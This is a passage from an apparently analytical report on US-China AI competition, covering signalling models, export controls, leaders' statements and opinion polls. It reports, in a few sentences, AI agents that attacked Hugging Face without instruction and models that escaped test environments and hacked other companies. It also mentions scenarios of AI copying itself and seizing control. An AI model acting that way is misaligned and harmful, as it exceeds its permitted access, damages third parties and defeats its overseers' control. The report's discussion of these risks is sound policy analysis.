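With these numbers, neither side builds in about two-thirds of pairs, one side builds alone in 17 per cent, and both build in 16 per cent. If only one government in 10,000 would build regardless, neither side builds in about 96 per cent of pairs. If that share is above roughly 5.6 per cent, this pattern of messages breaks down, because too many governments would gain by sending a different message.

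Friendly words are therefore useful, but they are weak evidence of any one government's intentions. In 1935 Hitler signed an accord limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, without meaning to keep it. Baliga and Sjöström treat him as an insincere dove. A delegation at an AI forum would also struggle to judge sincerity, since a government that wanted restraint and one that only wanted its rival to slow down would both praise restraint.

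The result also requires most pairs of governments to be in a stag hunt, because players in a prisoner's dilemma build regardless of what they hear. Both governments must treat the messages as meaningful, and the model also has stable outcomes in which everyone ignores them. Baliga and Sjöström add that cheap talk does not solve the problem if the underlying cause is a faulty warning system. An AI agent that accidentally gets into a foreign power grid raises a similar problem. The other government would need facts about the agent, such as who ran it and whether they had shut it down, more than a statement of good intentions.

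In the model in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010), an adversary's cheap talk can change beliefs about its intentions, even between determined opponents. A threatened state can build arms or look for new allies, as well as fight or back down, so a hostile statement may provoke a reaction the speaker does not want.

### Signals that cost something

An action is better evidence of peaceful intent if a hostile government would be less willing to take it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of reassurance on this idea. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. His book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) extends the argument, and Yoder and Haynes describe the model behind it in *Signaling Under the Security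 Dilemma* (2020).

In the model, two governments meet twice, and each may be peaceful or hostile. A peaceful government gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other. A hostile government gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits the other. Either kind gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. The stakes are lower in the first meeting, so it can serve as a trial.

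Suppose each government thinks the other has only a 20 per cent chance of being peaceful. In a single meeting, a peaceful government would refuse to cooperate, because it would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other was peaceful too. Holding a trial meeting first can solve this problem if the stakes are right. If the trial's stakes are below 40 per cent of those in the second meeting, a hostile government has reason to behave well in the trial, because it can exploit the trust later. If the stakes are above about 67 per cent, a peaceful government finds cooperation too risky. Between those levels only peaceful governments cooperate, so two of them can recognise each other.

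Cheap talk is a test with nothing at stake, so a hostile government can pass it without giving anything up. Kydd concludes that two peaceful governments can always find suitable stakes for a test, however little they trust each other, but the range shrinks as trust falls. If each puts the chance that the other is peaceful at 10 per cent, the stakes must be between 20 and 25 per cent. Diplomats would find it hard to set stakes that precisely, and volunteers in Yoder and Haynes' laboratory cooperated less often than the model predicts.

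For AI, a suitable trial might be to delay one model's release so that foreign experts can examine its safety tests. A government set on winning would lose more from the delay than one that already wanted restraint. Admitting to an accident reveals less about intent, because it embarrasses both kinds of government.

Reassurance also cannot help when the distrust is justified. Kydd's book explains how two peaceful states can become hostile even when both reason correctly, but it also suggests that most spirals into hostility do not arise this way.

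### Learning how strong the rival is

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of competing laboratories, the team with the best score always wins, and bitter rivals are safer if they don't know each other's strength. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts the model to two states and makes the winner depend partly on luck.

The key quantity in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model is decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. Performance is again capability minus safety. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if decisiveness is 2, and an 88 per cent chance if it is 20. They expect decisiveness to be low early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end.

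Learning a rival's capability can make a state more or less careful, depending on the gap between them. Cutting corners is unlikely to change the result if the gap is wide, so both sides can take more care, but a narrow gap gives both a strong reason to cut corners. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, open information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Decisiveness measures how much a lead improves the chance of winning; at 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance.

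Luck matters so much here because it gives states that know they are evenly matched less reason to cut safety. Giving up a little safety no longer improves their chances much, so they quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that gamble, and luck changes their behaviour more slowly.

This means the earlier warning about openness does not apply to every race. Two governments that learn they are nearly level may remain careful if they think the race will be long and unpredictable. If they think a few weeks' lead will settle it, the same news could make both drop precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that unfounded hype about fast and certain progress can add to the risk.

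The historical examples fit the model, though they were chosen to illustrate it. Sputnik's launch in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was further along than Washington had thought. President Eisenhower, who had given speed a low priority, then pushed the American programme forward, and the first US satellite was in orbit by January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, assembled six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. This is a weak argument for secrecy, because other countries could not plan for an arsenal they didn't know about.

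Baliga and Sjostrom, in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, find another way secrecy can discourage countries from arming. A small country that refuses inspections may deter a larger one without building weapons, because the larger country can't be sure the small one has none. Allowing inspections would remove that protection and give the small country more reason to arm. But the uncertainty may not prevent an attack.

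A disaster could come from the loser's AI as well as the winner's, since both countries will run powerful systems before either wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this makes a race more dangerous, because each side gives up speed for its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. If enmity is 1 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, making both sides' precautions equally important can halve the level of safety each chooses.

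*The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the laggard stays out of one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When coming first is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

### Intentions, dangers and capabilities

A forum that exchanged all three kinds of information could make its members trust each other more and fear the technology more, yet still race harder because they had also learned that they were evenly matched. Whether talks slow the race therefore depends largely on the agenda.

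Warnings about danger have one practical advantage over promises because the other side can sometimes test them. If Chinese researchers report that a certain training method teaches models to deceive their testers, an American laboratory can try the method itself, but it cannot run a similar test on a promise to slow down. However, a country that is behind would gain if the leader slowed down, so it has a motive to exaggerate dangers, and the leader may therefore dismiss a true warning.

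Sharing a remedy can have the opposite effect from sharing a warning. Suppose evidence of danger has lowered the trust needed for restraint to 1/3, and one side then shares a fix that removes the danger. The payoffs of racing return to 3 and 2, and the trust needed rises back to 2/3. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, likewise finds that extra risk-taking can offset improvements in safety. Governments may still be right to share the fix, because a safe race is better than a dangerous one, but they should not expect it to slow the race.

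Real incident reports also mix warnings with information about a model's abilities. A report that agents escaped through a software flaw no human had noticed is a warning, but it also shows how good the model is at finding flaws. Officials could hide some of the model's abilities by leaving out its test scores and describing only how the safeguards failed, though a skilled reader could guess at the rest.

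### Why repeated meetings matter

A government that will need its rival to believe it next year has a reason not to lie this year. Fearon concludes that states learn nothing from announcements, but he allows that this conclusion changes if states meet often enough, in similar enough situations, to build reputations.

Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be honest or manipulative. An honest government's warnings prove true 90 per cent of the time, and a manipulative one's 30 per cent. After three warnings that prove true, A should be 96 per cent sure that B is honest. It would then give B's next warning an 88 per cent chance of being true, up from 60 per cent at the start. If that warning concerns a danger like the one in the illustrative game, the trust A needs in B's restraint falls to 37 per cent. The same warning at the first meeting would have lowered it only to 47 per cent. One false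 alarm after the three true warnings would cut A's confidence in B's honesty to 79 per cent.

Regular meetings can also help governments correct misreadings. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, find that misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation when they are public but to conflict when they are private. For example, American officials might mistake a stray Chinese AI agent for an attack and retaliate. If Beijing doesn't know what they saw, the retaliation looks unprovoked. If the Americans explained at a meeting what they had seen, Beijing could at least respond to what they believed had happened.

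A government can also use a good record to deceive its rival. It could report small accidents honestly for years so that its rival suspects nothing when it hides a large one. Trials with low stakes have the same weakness. Reputation also matters less near the end of a race, because a government that expects to win soon may no longer care whether its rival believes it.

### Limits of the models

States that understand each other perfectly may still go to war because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain, which is Fearon's other explanation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this problem in particular creates a serious risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence. A government might sincerely promise never to use such a system against its rival, but the rival couldn't hold it to that promise once the system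 existed.

Modelers also decide in advance who knows what. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that real states choose what to disclose and can spy on each other, so officials may arrive at a forum already knowing much of what their counterparts plan to say. Baliga and Sjöström note that extremists who dislike better relations may try to frighten the other country's leader into arming, and a model with one speaker per country leaves them out.

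The result also depends on the share of governments that would race whatever their rival did. Only two countries lead on AI, so nobody can measure that share by counting governments. American and Chinese officials would each have to judge the other's government from what it has said and done.

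## What governments say and do: strategies, speeches and export controls

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Congress had created the commission, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. Its members took seriously China's stated goal of leading the world by 2030. They wanted American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's, and government spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. But they recommended restraint over nuclear weapons, urging the United States to affirm that only people may order their use and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

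### American plans

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission went further in 2024 by calling for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI. It wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their orders priority for supplies. Congress founded the commission in 2000 to look for security risks in trade with China, so its alarm is less telling than the same alarm from the Treasury would be. Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he ordered the Genesis Mission in November 2025, but that programme aims to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build AGI.

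The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opens with the claim that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The administration is therefore competing for market share as much as for weapons, and the plan is mostly about building data centres faster, cutting regulation and selling American AI to allies. It also promises government testing of frontier models for security risks and research on controlling AI systems, which it justifies on the grounds that the armed forces can't easily use systems whose behaviour they can't predict. The plan expresses fear of falling behind throughout but barely mentions loss of control.

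### Chinese plans

China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national AI plan in July 2017. The council wanted China to match the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan a year. It noted that the major developed countries already treated AI as a strategy for national power. Four years later, Schmidt's commission likewise cited China's ambitions.

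A government can plan to lead the world in AI without planning to reach superintelligence first. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, argued in February 2026 that Beijing and Washington understand AGI differently. In his view, Americans see a winner-take-all contest, while Chinese leaders assume that if the United States gets there first, Chinese industry will soon close the gap, as it did with electric cars and smartphones. The Russian technology site iXBT summarises his argument in *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ* (2026), along with a similar remark by Yang Qiang, a Hong Kong computer scientist. Yang compared AI to the internet, which began in the United States before Chinese companies caught up and took the lead in consumer apps.

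China's spending priorities fit Chan's reading fairly well. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for how widely factories, hospitals and households use AI, but no target date for AGI. A government that expects to catch up anyway has less to fear from coming second and less reason to strike first, which reduces one of the dangers *The Manhattan Trap* describes.

Chinese leaders have also worried publicly about keeping control of AI. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he asked for early-warning and emergency systems. Two months earlier the government had added AI security to its national emergency plan. The first edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance from 2024, describes a possible future in which AI systems copy themselves, gather resources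 and try to take control from people. These texts are better evidence of official concern than a speech to foreigners would be, because their main readers are Chinese officials and companies.

China's government promotes open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, despite its concern about control. Developers can't recall an open model if they later find it is dangerous. China's policy looks more like an attempt to develop AI quickly and manage the risks along the way than like restraint.

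### Chips, DeepSeek and the American response

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, without a licence. Officials cited military uses as the reason. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". China could not satisfy the United States on those terms by promising to stay a little behind.

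Nvidia responded to the rule with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips that exchanged data slowly enough to fall within the limits. In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China, which surprised many people in Washington. Seven weeks later the Commerce Department banned the H800 as well. In May 2024 China set up a fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its chip industry. On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

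The last exchange is the clearest case of action and reaction, because Beijing answered within a day. The chip fund is a weaker case, because China had set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and published targets for making its own chips in 2015, long before the controls. The controls probably did more to change demand from Chinese companies, many of which had preferred Nvidia's products to domestic ones but now needed a second supplier.

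On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that came close to the best American models at reasoning problems. DeepSeek said that the final training run of R1's base model had used 2,048 H800 chips and cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

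Some people concluded that the controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to do more with less. Amodei drew the opposite lesson in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that the release made controls "even more existentially important" than they had been a week earlier. DeepSeek's H800 chips do not settle the matter, because Nvidia could legally sell them to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's founder complained in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo, not money, which suggests that the controls did hurt the company.

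In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China after the H800 ban. In May it warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere could break American law. So a Chinese success that relied partly on American chips led to tighter limits on chips, which gave China another reason to make its own. Each step made sense to the government that took it, as the security dilemma predicts. But this is not evidence that either country became less careful, because export controls and new chip factories do not directly shorten safety testing.

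The tightening did not last. Mint's *How America’s dizzying AI strategy plays into China’s hands* describes an administration that began by promoting chip exports and, a year later, was warning about Chinese AI. By August 2026 officials were considering a ban on Chinese models and accusing Chinese laboratories of stealing American intellectual property.

### How far ahead the United States is

Public estimates of the American lead depend heavily on the test. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two in the thirteen months to February 2025. Those figures come from a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers, which is a poor guide to how well a model does long or difficult work. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated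 in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

More recent scores show a clear American lead. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the highest score among open models. That is about a fifth lower than Claude's score. These results don't show whether the gap has grown since early 2025, because the two tests measure different things. Laboratories also keep some models to themselves, so outsiders cannot compare each country's best systems.

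Officials can use these numbers to support almost any policy, citing the two per cent to argue for speeding up or the seven months to argue for slowing down. Trump uses the lead itself as a reason not to slow down.

### The companies' call to slow down

Trump made that argument after a surprising appeal from the industry. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI systems were starting to help build their successors, which could make progress too fast for people to follow. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to.

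Amodei proposed three steps, described in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. First, outside evaluators would get the same access to a laboratory as its employees. Anthropic promised to grant this access whatever others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. The third step, agreement with authoritarian governments, would be much harder. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

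The appeal asks Anthropic to slow down too, so it is hard to read as a simple sales pitch. But Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower race. A leader loses less than its rivals if everyone slows down together. Karpf accepts that competition for customers and investors makes the dangers worse, but he doesn't think the companies should set the pace.

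Amodei also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation. The Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. To a reader in Beijing, he was proposing that China slow down while the United States kept it behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model of a race with a clear leader, the country behind has the stronger reason to keep racing, and export controls that preserve the gap would strengthen that reason.

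### Beijing's reply

On 14 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, about the companies' appeal. He replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day he sounded more concerned about the technology, saying that AI was developing so fast that governments had to strengthen safeguards promptly to stop it "getting out of control". Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities had released the third edition of their safety framework on the 14th.

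Guo rejected the appeal and its American terms without denying the danger. He wanted the United Nations to be the main place for making rules, and said that no single country or company could find solutions alone. China has more influence at the UN than in a group of American laboratories, so a government that only wanted a better bargaining position would be expected to give the same answer. The Associated Press reported that the head of China's Ministry of State Security, its main intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. An intelligence chief has less need than a diplomat to sound agreeable, so his concern is probably sincere.

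### Trump's reply

On 13 September, Trump blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he also thought winning would help address the risks. Bessent made much the same argument in November.

Over the next two weeks, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI in remarks at the United Nations, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), and told a Los Angeles audience by telephone that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position. Then on 29 September, he and the heads of leading technology companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include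 independent audits, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026).

His administration was divided over AI safety. According to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, some officials wanted stronger safety measures after models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. Others warned that rules would stifle innovation, and many were wary of weakening the US lead over China. The president was also reluctant to interfere because of the hundreds of billions of dollars invested in AI.

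In November, after the Democrats had won the midterm elections, Trump told *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind guardrails but opposed any that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports. The following week, in Shenzhen, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). He opposed any international regulation of it. At the same meeting, Xi asked the United States and China to address AI's security risks and keep it under human control, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

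Trump changed his view of the danger between September and November, but not his view of China. One of his reasons, that "China has no guardrails," is wrong. He gave it in the *60 Minutes* interview, which Financial Express' *China has no guardrails* quotes. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow binding rules, and many must pass a government security assessment first. Those rules mostly concern political content and barely address loss of control, so an informed American could still think them inadequate. Officials could correct Trump's mistake in a single meeting, but that might not change policy, since a president who likes the lead for its own sake can find another reason to protect it.

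Amodei (2026) turned to Congress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing principles for a law on frontier AI. According to IBTimes UK, they include compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, and limits on developing or releasing models that fail the safety requirements. Unlike September's voluntary standards, such a law would bind American companies whatever China did.

### Countries that depend on other people's AI

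Most governments can't hope to lead the world in AI, but they fear depending on a foreign supplier that may raise its prices, change its terms or cut them off. In January 2025, for example, the Biden administration announced a rule that let 18 close partners buy American AI chips freely but capped sales to most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India. Poland is a NATO ally and had done nothing to provoke the limit. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply with it, but governments had seen how easily Washington could ration chips.

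Also in January 2025, the British government published a plan for the country to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". The European Union announced plans for large computing centres, and South Korea later paid several domestic companies to compete to build a national model. India has subsidised computing power for local developers. Some of this is ordinary industrial policy that governments would probably have pursued anyway. It is racing only where governments accept less caution to catch up. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance warned other countries that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Later that year, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the EU's own AI law.

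Other governments have chosen a supplier and tried to make the relationship safer. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, which the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, Qatar and the United Kingdom, signed on 15 November 2026. The declaration may reduce the partners' fear of being cut off, but the Chinese government may see it as ten countries organising to keep China out.

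Lizzi C. Lee, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, said that American and Chinese officials each want to make sure the other side cannot gain a technological chokepoint over them. Frank talks about runaway AI agents would do little to ease this worry, because both countries have used their power to cut off chips or minerals.

### Whether there is a race at all

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that there is little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. In *When the chips are down* (2026), he and three co-authors examine technology companies as "power brokers" in the rivalry. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of large technology companies, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the industry uses the race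 to win public support and escape regulation.

There is good evidence that companies promoted the story. Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied data for training AI and had contracts with the US military. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement and quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen named Chinese global dominance as the greatest risk of AI. In a March 2025 submission, which Abiri quotes, OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

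Abiri, a law professor in China, asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win the AI race, rather than whether the race is real. He argues that three things would have to be true: the country's lead would have to last, rules would have to slow innovation substantially, and the extra speed would have to make the country safer overall. He rejects all three, arguing that rivals catch up within months, clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and unsafe models give criminals and enemies new tools.

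His point about short leads is persuasive against anyone who wants a permanent commercial advantage, but less so against someone who holds the dominance doctrine, for whom even a two-month lead could be decisive. His evidence that rules cost little comes largely from environmental regulation, and a laboratory that must delay a model for three months is in a different position from a car factory that installs a filter. His point about politics is stronger. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which its supporters defended as necessary to beat China, though that argument did not stop the Senate from removing the ban by 99 votes to 1.

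Supporters of an American lead answer that the rivalry is real, no matter who profits from talking about it. In an essay about two possible outcomes in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries will shape the rules for AI. It says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is to avoid helping China catch up. Anthropic would gain if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but that doesn't make the argument false. Chinese planners did set out to lead the world in AI by 2030. American security agencies have also accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models by training on their answers, a technique called distillation. China's Commerce Ministry calls the accusation groundless and says many companies use the technique.

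If Chinese developers do learn much from American models, faster American development also speeds up China's. The Conversation's article, by a scholar of international relations and technology, concludes that slowing American development would slow China's too. The leader would then lose less by slowing down than most of the formal models assume, but only while China stays behind and keeps copying.

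The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest, because their main claims can both be true. Ó hÉigeartaigh denies that China is sprinting towards superintelligence, while Anthropic claims that China is a serious competitor and would misuse a lead. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, rejects the idea that the winner takes all, which he says policymakers and most think tanks in Washington have adopted. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he warns that this idea raises the risk of a conflict, possibly over Taiwan. In his view and Chan's, the two countries are competing, but only the United States believes that the competition will end with a winner. Talks could help with that difference if American officials were willing to believe what Chinese officials told them.

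### Reading motives from words and actions

What governments gave up is better evidence of what they wanted than their speeches, which required little sacrifice. In July 2025 the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent. An administration that believed second place would mean permanent defeat would probably not sell China the means to catch up. These decisions suggest that revenue and Nvidia's lobbying mattered a good deal, or that officials did not believe their own most alarming statements.

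Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave another explanation, that the sales were meant to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. If he meant it, the sales were part of the competition, because they would take customers from Huawei. The decision is consistent with greed, complacency and strategy, and officials probably supported it for different reasons.

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible hidden controls in its H20 chip and discouraged companies from buying it. China seems to have feared dependence on American chips more than finishing a few months behind, and to have accepted slower progress to reduce that dependence. Otherwise it would have taken every chip it could get. It may have given up less than it appeared to, since Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad. Refusing the H20 may also have been a way to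 bargain for something better.

In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to revoke President Biden's main order on AI safety, complaining that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. That passage did not mention China. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek set off a fall in stock prices. DeepSeek then gave the administration a better argument for a policy it had already chosen. At least some of the deregulation that officials now justify by the race would therefore probably have happened without a Chinese rival, and reassurance from Beijing would not reverse it.

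Chinese motives are harder to date because the leadership argues in private. Officials have asked for both speed and safety since 2017, and Guo repeated in September that China gives "equal emphasis" to development and security. A foreign government can't tell from that formula which of the two Beijing would sacrifice if a laboratory had a powerful model ready that had done badly in safety tests.

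## Surveys, experiments and simulation exercises

Governments avoid saying whether they would give up speed for safety in AI, but most Americans tell pollsters that they would. In October 2026, 64 per cent told the AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, that AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while a little under half thought the same about competing with China.

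### What the public wants

Americans also tend to choose caution when pollsters ask them to choose between caution and speed on AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, in which eight in ten preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports much the same preference for caution among 75 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans in a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution.

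Some of the support for caution in polls comes from the wording, since few people will say they are against being careful. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes a better question, because it included a possible downside. In April 2026, a majority of voters still preferred stricter rules when told that the United States might lose its lead as a result.

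Survey respondents answer differently when asked about leadership alone. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 43 per cent of Americans thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI, while 22 per cent thought it unimportant. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports higher support for American leadership.

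In a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, most wanted to slow AI down but also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Both could happen if China slowed down too. People who answer this way seem to want joint restraint and to fear being left behind, which is roughly the position of a government in a stag hunt. Asking about a slowdown that both countries had agreed to would test this reading directly.

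Public fear of falling behind is based on unreliable information. In the same June survey, by the Pew Research Center, 36 per cent said China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent said the United States was, and a third were not sure. Recent test scores suggest that the United States is ahead. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that Gallup found in September 2025 that only 15 per cent of Americans were confident their country would have the most advanced AI in ten years.

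The polls don't suggest that this fear makes people want to race, since the groups more likely to think China is ahead were not the keenest. Republicans were less likely than the public as a whole to think China was ahead (30 per cent against 36), but more likely than Democrats to value American leadership (54 per cent against 34). Women were more likely than men to think China was ahead, and in the Fox News poll they were also more likely to prefer a slower pace. The comparison is weak because these groups differ in many other ways, but it gives little reason to think that correcting the public's view of China would change how fast people want to go.

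Chinese people appear less worried about AI in general. In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited by Stanford University's AI Index, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. But liking AI products does not imply wanting to beat the United States. People in countries allied with the United States do not always favour it either. When a poll asked Canadians to compare the two countries on AI, 40 per cent favoured China and 27 per cent the United States, as Wilkins reports on the technology site Futurism. In Britain, 44 per cent favoured China and 26 per cent the United States.

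Polls are poor evidence of what officials fear. Most respondents have never had to think about export controls or model testing, and they face no consequences for a wrong answer. Polls are more useful for judging what voters would accept from a leader. An American president who agreed to a slowdown with China would probably have many voters' support. But public opinion does not force a president to change course. In October, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and he continued to put the American lead first.

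### An experiment on the arms race story

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, tried to find out what would change people's minds, using a representative survey of 2,000 American adults. They told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. Three other groups each read one short news article:

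- The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a senior national security official.
- The second warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

In the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

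On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to one hardly predicted their answers to the other (a correlation of −0.05). Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The call to stay ahead did not noticeably increase readers' support for military spending, and no article clearly affected support for cooperation.

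That exception is hard to interpret, because the article quoting Hawking contained the same warning about war and had no clear effect. Readers may have responded to Musk himself, or the result may be due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If none of the articles had an effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a one-in-four chance of at least one result looking significant at the 5 per cent level. The experiment also cannot measure how the story of an arms race affects people, because the comparison group had heard it too.

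*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* tested whether imagining a crisis changes how likely people think the US and China are to cooperate. About half of 42 people from a LessWrong channel first imagined being a US president whose advisers report a Chinese breakthrough in AI. All 42 then estimated how likely the two countries were to cooperate in four ways. The scenario may have raised the estimates, but groups of about 21 volunteers from one online community are too small for a firm conclusion.

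### Promises in laboratory games

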